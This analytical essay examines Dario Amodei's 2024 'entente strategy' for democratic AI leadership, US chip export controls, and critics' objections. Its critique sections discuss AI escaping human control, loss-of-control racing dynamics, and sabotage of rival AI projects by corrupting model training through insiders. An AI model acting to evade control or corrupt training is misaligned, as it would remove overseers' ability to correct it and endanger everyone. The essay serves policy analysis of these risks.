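# Dario Amodei's entente strategy and its roots in his earlier views on China

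## Amodei, Anthropic and US chip controls before October 2024

Dario Amodei is an American artificial intelligence researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay mostly about the good that AI might do. In a part on international politics, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in "powerful AI", his term for systems that exceed top human experts in most fields and can work autonomously in many copies. The coalition would deny key inputs, above all advanced chips, to its rivals, of which China is the most important. It would offer to share the benefits with countries that joined.

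The origin of the proposal is disputed. Amodei may have held these views for years before setting them out in public, or he may have revised them as the technology and the politics around it changed. Some critics, including the chipmaker Nvidia, suspect that commercial interest has shaped what he says. Judging between these accounts requires some knowledge of his career and of what the US government had done about chips before he wrote.

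### From Baidu to Anthropic

Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, then studied proteins in and around tumours at Stanford. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, traces his move into AI to this period, when the problems of biology seemed to him too complex for human researchers alone. He started his first AI job in November 2014 at Baidu, a Chinese search company that had given the AI researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to build a team. Amodei worked at its laboratory in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley.

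The team worked on speech recognition and found that accuracy improved steadily as it added data, computing power and model size. Amodei told Big Technology that these "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. Researchers later measured the same pattern in language models and named it the "scaling laws". The finding matters for his later politics because someone who believes that more computing power reliably yields more capable AI has a reason to think that control of chips strongly affects who leads in AI.

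The Baidu laboratory broke up, and accounts of its troubles differ. Big Technology describes turf battles and interference from powerful figures in China, which led many staff to leave. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026), a Chinese-language history, describes a contest between Ng's Californian group and Baidu's search engineers in Beijing. The Beijing speech team narrowly won an internal test, yet its leader lost his position and Ng took over his staff. Neither account describes Amodei drawing a political lesson from the episode, so they don't support reading his later views on China back into it.

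Some Chinese commentators nonetheless enjoy the irony of Amodei's time at Baidu. 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), roughly "Baidu's fiercest former employee", remarks that a founder now so guarded towards Chinese technology firms got his start at one. The short biography on Amodei's own website mentions OpenAI, Google Brain, Princeton and Stanford, but not Baidu. The Hertz Foundation, which funded his graduate study, includes Baidu in its profile *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety*. A critic could see the omission as an attempt to hide an awkward fact. Amodei could as easily have left the job out because it lasted only about a year, and he discussed it openly with Big Technology.

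He then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories at the time, where he grew interested in safety and co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might misbehave. He stayed about ten months, then joined OpenAI in 2016. There he rose to vice president of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 per cent of its computing power for GPT-3. According to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, some colleagues thought he was too intent on keeping the technology's potential secret and on working with the government to address it. This recollection suggests that he was interested in the state's role before Anthropic existed, but it was published years later and does not mention China.

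Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and several others, after disputes over how its leaders were running it. They founded Anthropic in early 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). One of its first investors was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. Schmidt told Big Technology that he had bet on the person more than the concept.

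In 2021 Anthropic had 15 to 20 employees and no product. It released its Claude chatbot in July 2023, and two years later investors valued it at $61 billion. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at well over $1.5 trillion, and ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) reported that each of the seven founders expected to keep a stake worth more than $17 billion. There is therefore more reason to suspect a financial motive in Amodei's recent statements than in those of 2021, although a young company looking for investors has financial interests too.

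### Why chips matter, and who makes them

To train a modern AI model, engineers feed it huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each adjustment requires a vast amount of simple arithmetic, which specialised AI chips do faster than ordinary processors because they perform many of the calculations at once. A large training run links thousands of these chips, so its speed depends on how fast they exchange data as well as how fast each one calculates. Companies also need the chips to run the finished model for users and to carry out the experiments that lead to the next one. This computing capacity is usually called "compute".

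At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured the scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. By 2025, the cost of the largest models was heading towards billions of dollars.

Few companies can supply this hardware. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the leading AI chips but relies largely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC depends on machines from a handful of firms. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of machines for the most demanding step, printing the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment. A government that wants to slow a rival can therefore block sales of finished chips, of the machines the rival would need to make its own, or both.

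This narrow supply chain is the main practical argument for compute denial, the policy of keeping a rival from the chips, machines or rented computing power that advanced AI requires. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report that favours continued US leadership. Egan points out that compute is physical and comes from few places, whereas algorithms and know-how leak easily through published research and conversation.

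Egan's own figures raise a serious objection to the policy. Better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years, and a country with limited supplies could build it then. Amodei answered at the Council on Foreign Relations that the same improvements also help whoever has more chips, who can still build the better model at any given time. If both points hold, chip controls can preserve a gap at the frontier, but they cannot keep a rival from reaching any particular capability for long. The dispute over the entente strategy is largely about how much a state could gain from a lead of a year or two.

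### The controls of 2022 and 2023

Before 2018, US rules let American firms across the chip industry sell a wide range of products and services in China. Washington then began to tighten the rules, and by 2019 it had restricted chipmaking equipment. It went much further on 7 October 2022, with new rules that *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the most expansive export control action in decades.

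The rules covered both advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, computers that contained them, or goods destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to send equipment to any Chinese plant that made advanced memory chips or logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, would presume against a licence if the plant was Chinese-owned and decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational. Americans now needed permission to help such plants develop or produce advanced chips, and the rules also covered some goods made outside the United States.

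Officials gave military reasons first, saying that China was using advanced chips for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. They also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens and other human rights abuses, and one of them described American technological leadership as a matter of values as well as innovation. The rules also reflected a broader change of aim. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that in a public briefing a few days later, officials tied the controls to a speech that the national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, had given that September. Earlier policy had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

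The main restriction in the first version of the controls covered a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing performance and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, keeping most of the processing performance but reducing the exchange speed, which made them legal to sell.

On 17 October 2023 the government closed that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that data exchange speed would no longer count. A chip now needed a licence if it passed either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which relates processing power to the chip's size. The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed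 under the overall limit. Sellers had to give advance notice for chips just below the thresholds, and the government had 25 days to decide whether a sale could go ahead. Chinese companies could no longer get restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad, because the licence requirement now depended on where the parent company was headquartered. The government also extended the rules on chipmaking equipment to more types of machine and to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes.

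The controls still let Chinese developers rent computing power from third parties. The bureau invited public comment on that risk but did not yet regulate it. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists rented computing among the parts of the supply chain still open to China, along with open-source technology, older types of chip and some advanced chips under licence.

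For the two years before October 2024, declared US policy had been to pursue a large technological lead over China, with chip controls as a principal means. If Amodei endorsed the controls after October 2022, he was supporting existing policy and might have picked up both the idea and the vocabulary from Washington. A similar argument from before October 2022 would be much stronger evidence that he had reached the view independently. If he said nothing on the subject before then, that is harder to interpret, because there was no AI chip rule to endorse, although the equipment restrictions of 2019 had already put the general idea in circulation.

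### Three readings of the essay

The essay may have made public a long-held conviction. If so, recognisably the same claims should appear earlier in less public places, such as internal documents, specialist interviews and technical papers. The record would have to show Amodei arguing that democracies in particular should lead, or that they should keep chips from their rivals. A general worry that governments might misuse AI would not be enough, because nearly everyone in the field shares it. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that as AI systems became more powerful he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly", which suggests that he had become more outspoken about a belief he already held. But he gave the approach of powerful AI as his reason for speaking up, and a person who had changed his mind could say much the same.

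If Amodei had changed his mind, we would expect him to make a claim that was absent from his earlier statements, or at odds with them, soon after some fact that could reasonably have prompted it. Ideally he would name the fact himself. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model early in 2025 and alarmed many people in Washington about how close China had come. That could explain a change in what Amodei said afterwards, but not an essay he published in October 2024.

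The remaining explanation is that Amodei adapts his claims to his audience or to Anthropic's interests. If so, officials should hear about China while researchers or customers in the same months hear something else, or his claims should shift when Anthropic stands to gain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has bluntly made the charge of self-interest, saying of Amodei: "He believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it." An Nvidia spokesperson spoke of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms that ask for them. Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie. Both men have money at stake, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so neither's account of the other's motives is strong evidence on its own.

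Adaptation is also the easiest of the three to allege and the hardest to test. Every speaker chooses what to stress for a given audience, so a difference in emphasis proves little unless the statements conflict or Amodei leaves out something that a particular audience would have disliked. An interest that stays constant cannot explain a change in what he says. Belief and interest may support the same position for a safety-minded company whose foreign rivals would lose their chips, and in that case his statements alone cannot show which one motivated him. Statements that harmed Anthropic, for example by losing it a customer, a supplier or a government's goodwill, are more informative.

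The parts of Amodei's position may have different origins, so each needs its own date. He could have feared authoritarian uses of AI for a decade, come to support chip controls only after seeing them work, and added the language of alliance because it appealed to policymakers.

This account rests on public statements, which are imperfect evidence of private belief. A chief executive speaks with investors, regulators and employees in mind, and may keep quiet about a view for years because voicing it would be useless or damaging. Later recollections can also be unreliable. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, Amodei said that he and his future co-founders had realised in 2019 and 2020 that AI would probably have serious national security implications. He may well be right, but he said this while campaigning for export controls, and a document from 2020 making the same point would be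 much stronger evidence.

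## What the October 2024 essay proposes, and the main objections

The entente strategy takes up only two paragraphs of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much longer essay mainly about medicine, mental health, poverty and work. They appear in the fourth of its five parts, "Peace and governance". Amodei called the strategy his "current guess" and thought that specialists, including some in international relations, could write a much better version of the whole essay. Critics have still treated the two paragraphs as a manifesto, and much of the later argument about his views depends on how the paragraphs are worded.

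The strategy assumes AI far more capable than the chatbots of 2024. Amodei thought that the computers used to train a powerful AI model could later run millions of copies of it. Each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and could do anything a person can do through a computer. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. A government with sole use of such a workforce could use it to design weapons as easily as to cure diseases, and most of the strategy follows from that possibility.

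### Why AI might not favour democracy

Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would do the same for democracy or peace. Medicine has no intelligent opponent, whereas both sides in a conflict can use the same technology, so a general advance in AI favours neither in particular. He also thought AI would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and autocrats depend on both.

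In January 2026, Amodei explained the danger more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*. An autocrat today needs soldiers, police and censors, and some of them will refuse the worst orders. Amodei argued that AI would remove this limit because machines could carry out the orders instead. A government could use AI to read an entire population's communications and find disloyalty before it spread. It could also give people AI companions that got to know them over years and gradually changed their opinions.

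In the 2024 essay, Amodei relied more on a run of failed predictions. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought they had put war behind them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama later wrote of the "End of History", a final triumph of liberal democracy. US policymakers expected free trade to liberalise China, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. Amodei concluded that a good outcome would take deliberate effort. He wrote that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second aim goes well beyond self-defence, which affects how the governments of those countries would see the plan.

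### From a temporary lead to an "eternal 1991"

The strategy begins with a coalition of democracies trying to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its own supply chain, build larger models with more computing power as fast as it could, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.

The coalition would then use its lead to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. As the carrot, it would offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. As more of the world joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to give up competing with the coalition, in return for the same benefits and to avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

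Amodei compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal. The United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for research and energy in return for a promise not to use it for weapons. The precedent is less reassuring than he implies, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition that shared AI could face the same problem, although it would keep more control by selling access to models run in its own datacentres than by handing over the models.

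If all this worked, Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their lead into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He admitted that this would be very difficult and would require close cooperation between governments and private AI companies such as his own, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick.

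He then turned to politics within countries. Democracies with the best AI could counter propaganda from autocracies and provide information services that those governments lacked the technical ability to block or monitor. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia, and wrote that dictators would be "powerless to block or censor" it. He also expected better health and education to help democracy. But the AI Popović is a tool for weakening governments from within, and a ruling party that read the passage would have good reason to see itself as a target.

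Amodei didn't name the members of the coalition, say how large a lead would be enough, or explain how anyone would check that a rival had stopped competing. Countries would apparently receive the benefits in exchange for political support rather than democratic reform, so a friendly autocracy might qualify.

He named China only once in this part of the essay, in the remark about free trade. Elsewhere he used it as an economic benchmark, hoping that sub-Saharan Africa might reach China's present income per person within five to ten years of powerful AI. When he described the strategy, he wrote of "adversaries" and "autocracies". He almost certainly meant mainly China, because he raised the prospect of a second Cold War right after discussing trade's failure to liberalise China, and China was the main target of the US chip controls that his wording brings to mind. He was more explicit in his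 January 2026 essay, where he put the Chinese Communist Party first in a list of those most likely to misuse AI to seize power.

In a footnote, Amodei said that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation with long-standing ties to the US military, and that the paper "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. The footnote is evidence that other people were working on a similar plan by October 2024, but it doesn't show whether Amodei learned from them, influenced them or reached the same view separately.

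"Entente" is French for an understanding, and historians use it for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report on a series of crisis exercises, uses the word to mean an accommodation with China in the interest of safety, which is almost the opposite of Amodei's sense.

### The eight elements

The position divides into eight claims.

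1. AI decides the balance of power. Amodei expected a lead in powerful AI to bring military superiority and feared that authoritarian states could otherwise overpower democracies.
2. Abstaining hands AI to adversaries. He did not put this in so many words. It follows from his belief that market forces make the development of AI seem inevitable, combined with his view that democracies must set the terms on which it arrives.
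3. Deny chips and equipment. The coalition should block or delay its adversaries' access to both.
4. Protect model weights. Amodei never mentioned weights in the essay. The claim belongs to his position because a rival that stole a finished model would not need the chips to train it, and because he had told the US Senate in 2023 that the supply chain included the security of stored models.
5. Form a democratic coalition. He gave the task to a group of democracies, with no suggestion that the United States should act alone.
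6. Seek military superiority. He wanted the coalition to be clearly stronger than its adversaries, so parity would not be enough.
7. Offer benefits for joining. Other countries would share in the gains from AI if they supported the coalition.
8. Aim at a lasting democratic advantage. A temporary lead would serve as the means to a durable one.

A person can hold some of these positions without the rest. A government might deny chips and guard model weights to gain time for safety research, with no plan for military superiority or a new world order. By 2024 support for chip denial was common. Far fewer people combined military pressure with an offer to share the benefits, so an early trace of that combination in Amodei's views would be stronger evidence of his own conviction than support for chip denial alone.

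### A race that nobody wins

The plan requires the coalition to stay ahead, so critics have mostly attacked it as a call to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count Amodei among the industry leaders who advocate a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Amodei dislikes the term, but what he calls "powerful AI" is close to it.

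The two philosophers identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or is likely to start. Amodei only partly fits their description of a racer, because they also say racers give safety a lower priority, which he did not propose. But he asked the coalition to move fast and to slow its rivals, the two policies they expect a racer to adopt.

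Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racer's reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting although both would gain from mutual restraint. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the coalition and the second is its value to the rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Coalition races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

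The coalition scores higher by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival can reason in the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Only the order of the scores matters.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has studied AI safety since 2017, thinks this picture leaves out the most likely result, which is that both sides lose. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei that same month, he reads "scaling quickly" as code for racing to AGI. If the West does that, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively as soon as either builds an AGI that nobody can control.

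His argument depends on AGI arriving before the means to control it, which he expects for several reasons. Forecasters had come to expect AGI much sooner, while alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit human interests, had proved harder than many researchers expected. He writes that most alignment work trained language models not to say harmful things without changing what they were disposed to do. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, programming tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids was extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. These judgements by an informed researcher about the state of the field in 2024 make his forecast plausible, but they can't establish that control will come too late.

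Tegmark's objection weakens the case for racing, as a simple calculation shows. If a race ends in loss of control with probability *p*, and everyone then scores 0, the same as a state left at its rival's mercy, a coalition that races alone can expect 4(1 − *p*). That is better than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint only if *p* is below one in four. If loss of control is worse than subjection and scores −6, the threshold falls to one in ten. Tegmark considers it "overwhelmingly likely" that rapid scaling will produce AGI before anyone can control it, so on his estimate racing alone is far worse than mutual restraint.

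The result changes if the rival is certain to race. With loss of control scored at 0, a coalition that holds back gets 0 whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI, while a coalition that races can expect 2(1 − *p*). The coalition should hold back only if loss of control is worse than subjection and its own entry would make loss of control appreciably more likely. Tegmark's argument is therefore much stronger against starting a race than against staying in one that a rival will run regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is sure to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that each side can influence what the other does.

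Amodei has a partial answer. He agrees that AI could escape human control, but he wrote the 2024 essay about how the world might look "if everything goes right" and left the danger of misaligned AI for discussion elsewhere. A lead could also make AI easier to control, because a developer that is far enough ahead can stop to fix a fault without being overtaken. Chip denial is attractive on this view because it widens the lead without requiring the leader to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another argument, used by supporters of racing, that a general slowdown would also delay safety work. These supporters argue that researchers learn how to align advanced systems partly by studying them, and may later use AI to do some of the research.

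The answer is incomplete because Amodei also called for the coalition to scale quickly. If the coalition uses its lead to go faster, it can't also use that lead for safety, and in 2024 he gave no rule for choosing between the two. Assuming that everything goes right is reasonable in an essay about a hopeful future, but it is a weaker basis for a policy that governments would have to adopt before anyone knew whether control was possible.

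As an alternative to the entente strategy, Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, under national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to prove AGI safe before building it, with numerical guarantees such as regulators demand for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. He believes the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

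The comparison with medicines has an important weakness. A country that approves a dangerous drug mainly harms its own patients, but a government that secretly built AGI and kept control of it could gain power over everyone else. Self-interest is enough to enforce Tegmark's scheme only if governments share his belief that AGI would escape their control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary halt to AI development for similar reasons. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

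Tegmark and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can be brought under control in time and how much risk of failure is tolerable. A commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed to the underlying question of whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears dictatorship more may accept a risk of losing control that Tegmark would consider insane.

### The security dilemma

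Nathan Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, worries more about war between states than about runaway AI. His article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* replies to Amodei's January 2026 essay, but the objection applies equally to the 2024 plan. Robinson accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, another sees a threat and arms in response, and both become less safe. The word "entente" reminds him of the alliances of 1914, which turned a local crisis into a world war.

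He also disputes the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. He argues that whether a government represses its own people is a separate question from whether it attacks others, and that a country worried about its safety should consider only whether its rival is aggressive. By that test he considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing its wars from Vietnam to those after the September 2001 attacks and its recent use of force against Venezuela. He would rather see the two countries develop a common framework for AI, with a larger role for the United Nations.

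Amodei's 2024 essay contains more support for this objection than Robinson uses. In the usual security dilemma, a state that only wants to be safe is mistaken for a threat by its neighbour. The entente would openly seek military superiority, isolate its adversaries and give their citizens political tools that their governments could not block, so a Chinese official could feel threatened without misreading its aims.

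Amodei can reply that China's past conduct is a poor guide to what it would do with powerful AI. States restrain themselves partly because their neighbours can retaliate. Amodei wrote in 2026 that if only one country's armed forces had a "country of geniuses", they would constantly outsmart other countries, as in "a war between humans and mice". A government that had never invaded anyone might act differently once nobody could resist it. He also listed Taiwan among the democracies already facing cyberattacks, which conflicts with Robinson's picture of a China that threatens nobody abroad. Amodei's strategy would also give an adversary a share of the benefits if it stopped competing, whereas the alliances of 1914 offered their rivals no such way out.

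The first of these arguments applies to every country, however. If unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it, China has the same reason to fear an American-led coalition. By 2026 Amodei had partly addressed this objection. He named democracies and AI companies as possible abusers of AI and said that governments should never use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He also wanted the world to treat some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. But his firmest limits protect people who live in democracies, and would do little to reassure a foreign government that expected to face the coalition's weapons.

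The offer to share benefits has a similar weakness. An adversary that gave up competing would depend on a militarily superior coalition to keep its promises, and the coalition would have no obvious way to bind itself to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think preventive war is more likely when a country on the verge of AGI cannot credibly commit to not dominating others.

How damaging this is depends on whether China's AI effort responds to what the United States does. If the Chinese government intends to build powerful AI as fast as it can anyway, the entente adds little provocation and may gain time. If it is undecided, an announced plan for democratic superiority could persuade it to race. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe that a race to AGI was under way, although they accepted that political rhetoric had moved in that direction. In 2024, Amodei did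 not discuss how his proposal might change China's plans.

### Sabotage

Robinson expects a rival to respond by arming, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the rival to attack the project itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic, so the objection does not come only from people hostile to the company.

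Like Amodei, they start from the premise that advanced AI could overturn the balance of power. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example by disabling their infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or building effective missile defences, so its rivals' survival would be at its discretion.

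A rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to fear that the leading state would either succeed and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would act before the project was finished. Rivals would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, using hackers or blackmailed insiders to corrupt a model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, they might openly attack a datacentre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the datacentre.

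Defence would be hard. A datacentre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to spies and insiders. The three call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to stabilise it through clear warnings, inspections and datacentres far from cities.

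They mainly criticise a proposal by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. They picture a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and full of chips and leading researchers, and say China would never let it operate undisturbed. Amodei proposed a looser arrangement, in which a coalition of several countries would work with private companies and offer other states a share of the benefits.

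Their views are otherwise fairly close to Amodei's. They want to keep AI chips out of dangerous hands, favour making more of them in the United States, and reject the idea of selling them to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. They disagree with him about military superiority. They think a state can compete hard as long as no rival comes to believe that its survival is at stake, whereas Amodei wanted the adversary to conclude that it could no longer compete.

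Amodei has one good reply, because the entente is loose. A coalition that improved commercial models month by month, in dozens of datacentres that also served hospitals and banks, might never give its rival an obvious moment to strike. Amodei used similar reasoning in his 2026 essay to question nuclear deterrence, suggesting that a country could take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear point at which a nuclear response seemed appropriate. Threats of sabotage would have the same problem. Anyone who bombed an American datacentre would also risk war with a nuclear power, so deterrence would restrain saboteurs as well as the side that was ahead.

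He argued in the same essay that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI. If so, a coalition with a clear lead should become steadily better at stopping its rival's hackers. But the rival could foresee this and would have a reason to act before its chances got worse. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The episode fits their claim that states contemplate preventive action, but it also shows that a much stronger state may accept a rival's breakthrough rather than risk a war to prevent it.

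This dispute also depends on how a rival would react, but here Amodei's own premises weaken his argument. The more certain he is that AI will decide the balance of power, the stronger the case for getting ahead and the stronger the rival's motive to prevent it. He could avoid this problem by arguing that a lead would bring large advantages that the rival could tolerate, but such a lead would be unlikely to make the rival give up competing.

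### How long a lead lasts

Amodei's plan works only if the coalition's lead lasts long enough to be useful, and in 2024 he said little about how a temporary lead would become a durable one. Technology might make the lead durable if powerful AI helped build still more powerful AI and the leader pulled steadily further ahead. Amodei thought this feedback would probably occur but have less effect than people imagined, because experiments, data and physical construction would hold it back. In the 2024 essay he relied mostly on politics. The coalition would use its lead to gather allies and strike a bargain that would outlast the lead.

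His own forecasts give a rough idea of the time available. He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold acceleration. If weapons research sped up as much, a coalition one year ahead would have a lead worth about ten years of ordinary progress. That lead would be formidable, but it would consist mainly of designs until factories had built the weapons. The rival would begin its own acceleration a year later, helped by the falling cost of computation that Egan describes.

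A year is also very short for diplomacy. Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in a speech in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency that grew out of it was founded in 1957. Amodei's coalition would have to win over much of the world and persuade a nuclear-armed adversary to stop competing, perhaps in less time than that.

By January 2026 Amodei was giving a different reason to expect a lead to last. He warned of a "runaway advantage" if each generation of AI designed the next, and said that an authoritarian country must not reach that point first. He also estimated that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years. If he is right on both points, denying China chips would limit it throughout the critical period, and the coalition would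 not need to settle everything in a year. But this argument depends on self-reinforcing AI progress, whose effects he had played down in 2024.

Other researchers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by governments' belief that winning would bring an overwhelming and enduring advantage, is itself a serious danger to US security. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country builds AGI first.

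The RAND exercises offer some evidence of how much depends on this belief. Predd and colleagues ran the same scenario six times. Participants, advising an imaginary president, learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even one that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants disagreed about whether to race despite having received the same intelligence, but the exercises can't show which group was right.

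## What founding documents and early interviews say

By 2017 Amodei feared that a hostile government might misuse advanced AI, but he did not connect that fear with China or argue that democracies had to build the technology first. He was a researcher at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory with about 55 staff. That July he gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Robert Wiblin (2017) asked him mostly about technical safety research and how listeners could get into it.

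### Politics in the OpenAI years

When Wiblin asked about the dangers of superhuman AI, Amodei started with systems that pursue badly specified goals. He added that a disturbed individual, an organisation or a "nation state whose views are not aligned with humanity" might deliberately put a well-behaved system to bad use. He gave no example of such a state and did not say whether its form of government mattered.

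Wiblin also asked how developers could avoid an arms race that sacrificed safety, and Amodei hoped they could do it by cooperating. He said OpenAI was working with DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, partly because people who know each other can settle disagreements without fear. He hoped the same approach would work with others who joined in "once they see how powerful AI is", though he admitted it would not be easy. In 2024 he expected adversaries to cooperate only after the coalition had outmatched them, a view he did not offer in 2017 although Wiblin's question left room for it.

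China came up once in the interview, when Wiblin was going through places where a listener might work and asked whether there were any government projects or "Anything in China?" Amodei replied "Not that I'm aware of" and mentioned two Western institutes that studied AI risk. Because the question was about employers, his answer is weak evidence of whether he saw China as a rival. The interview was also probably recorded before China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which came out on 20 July 2017, the day before the interview did.

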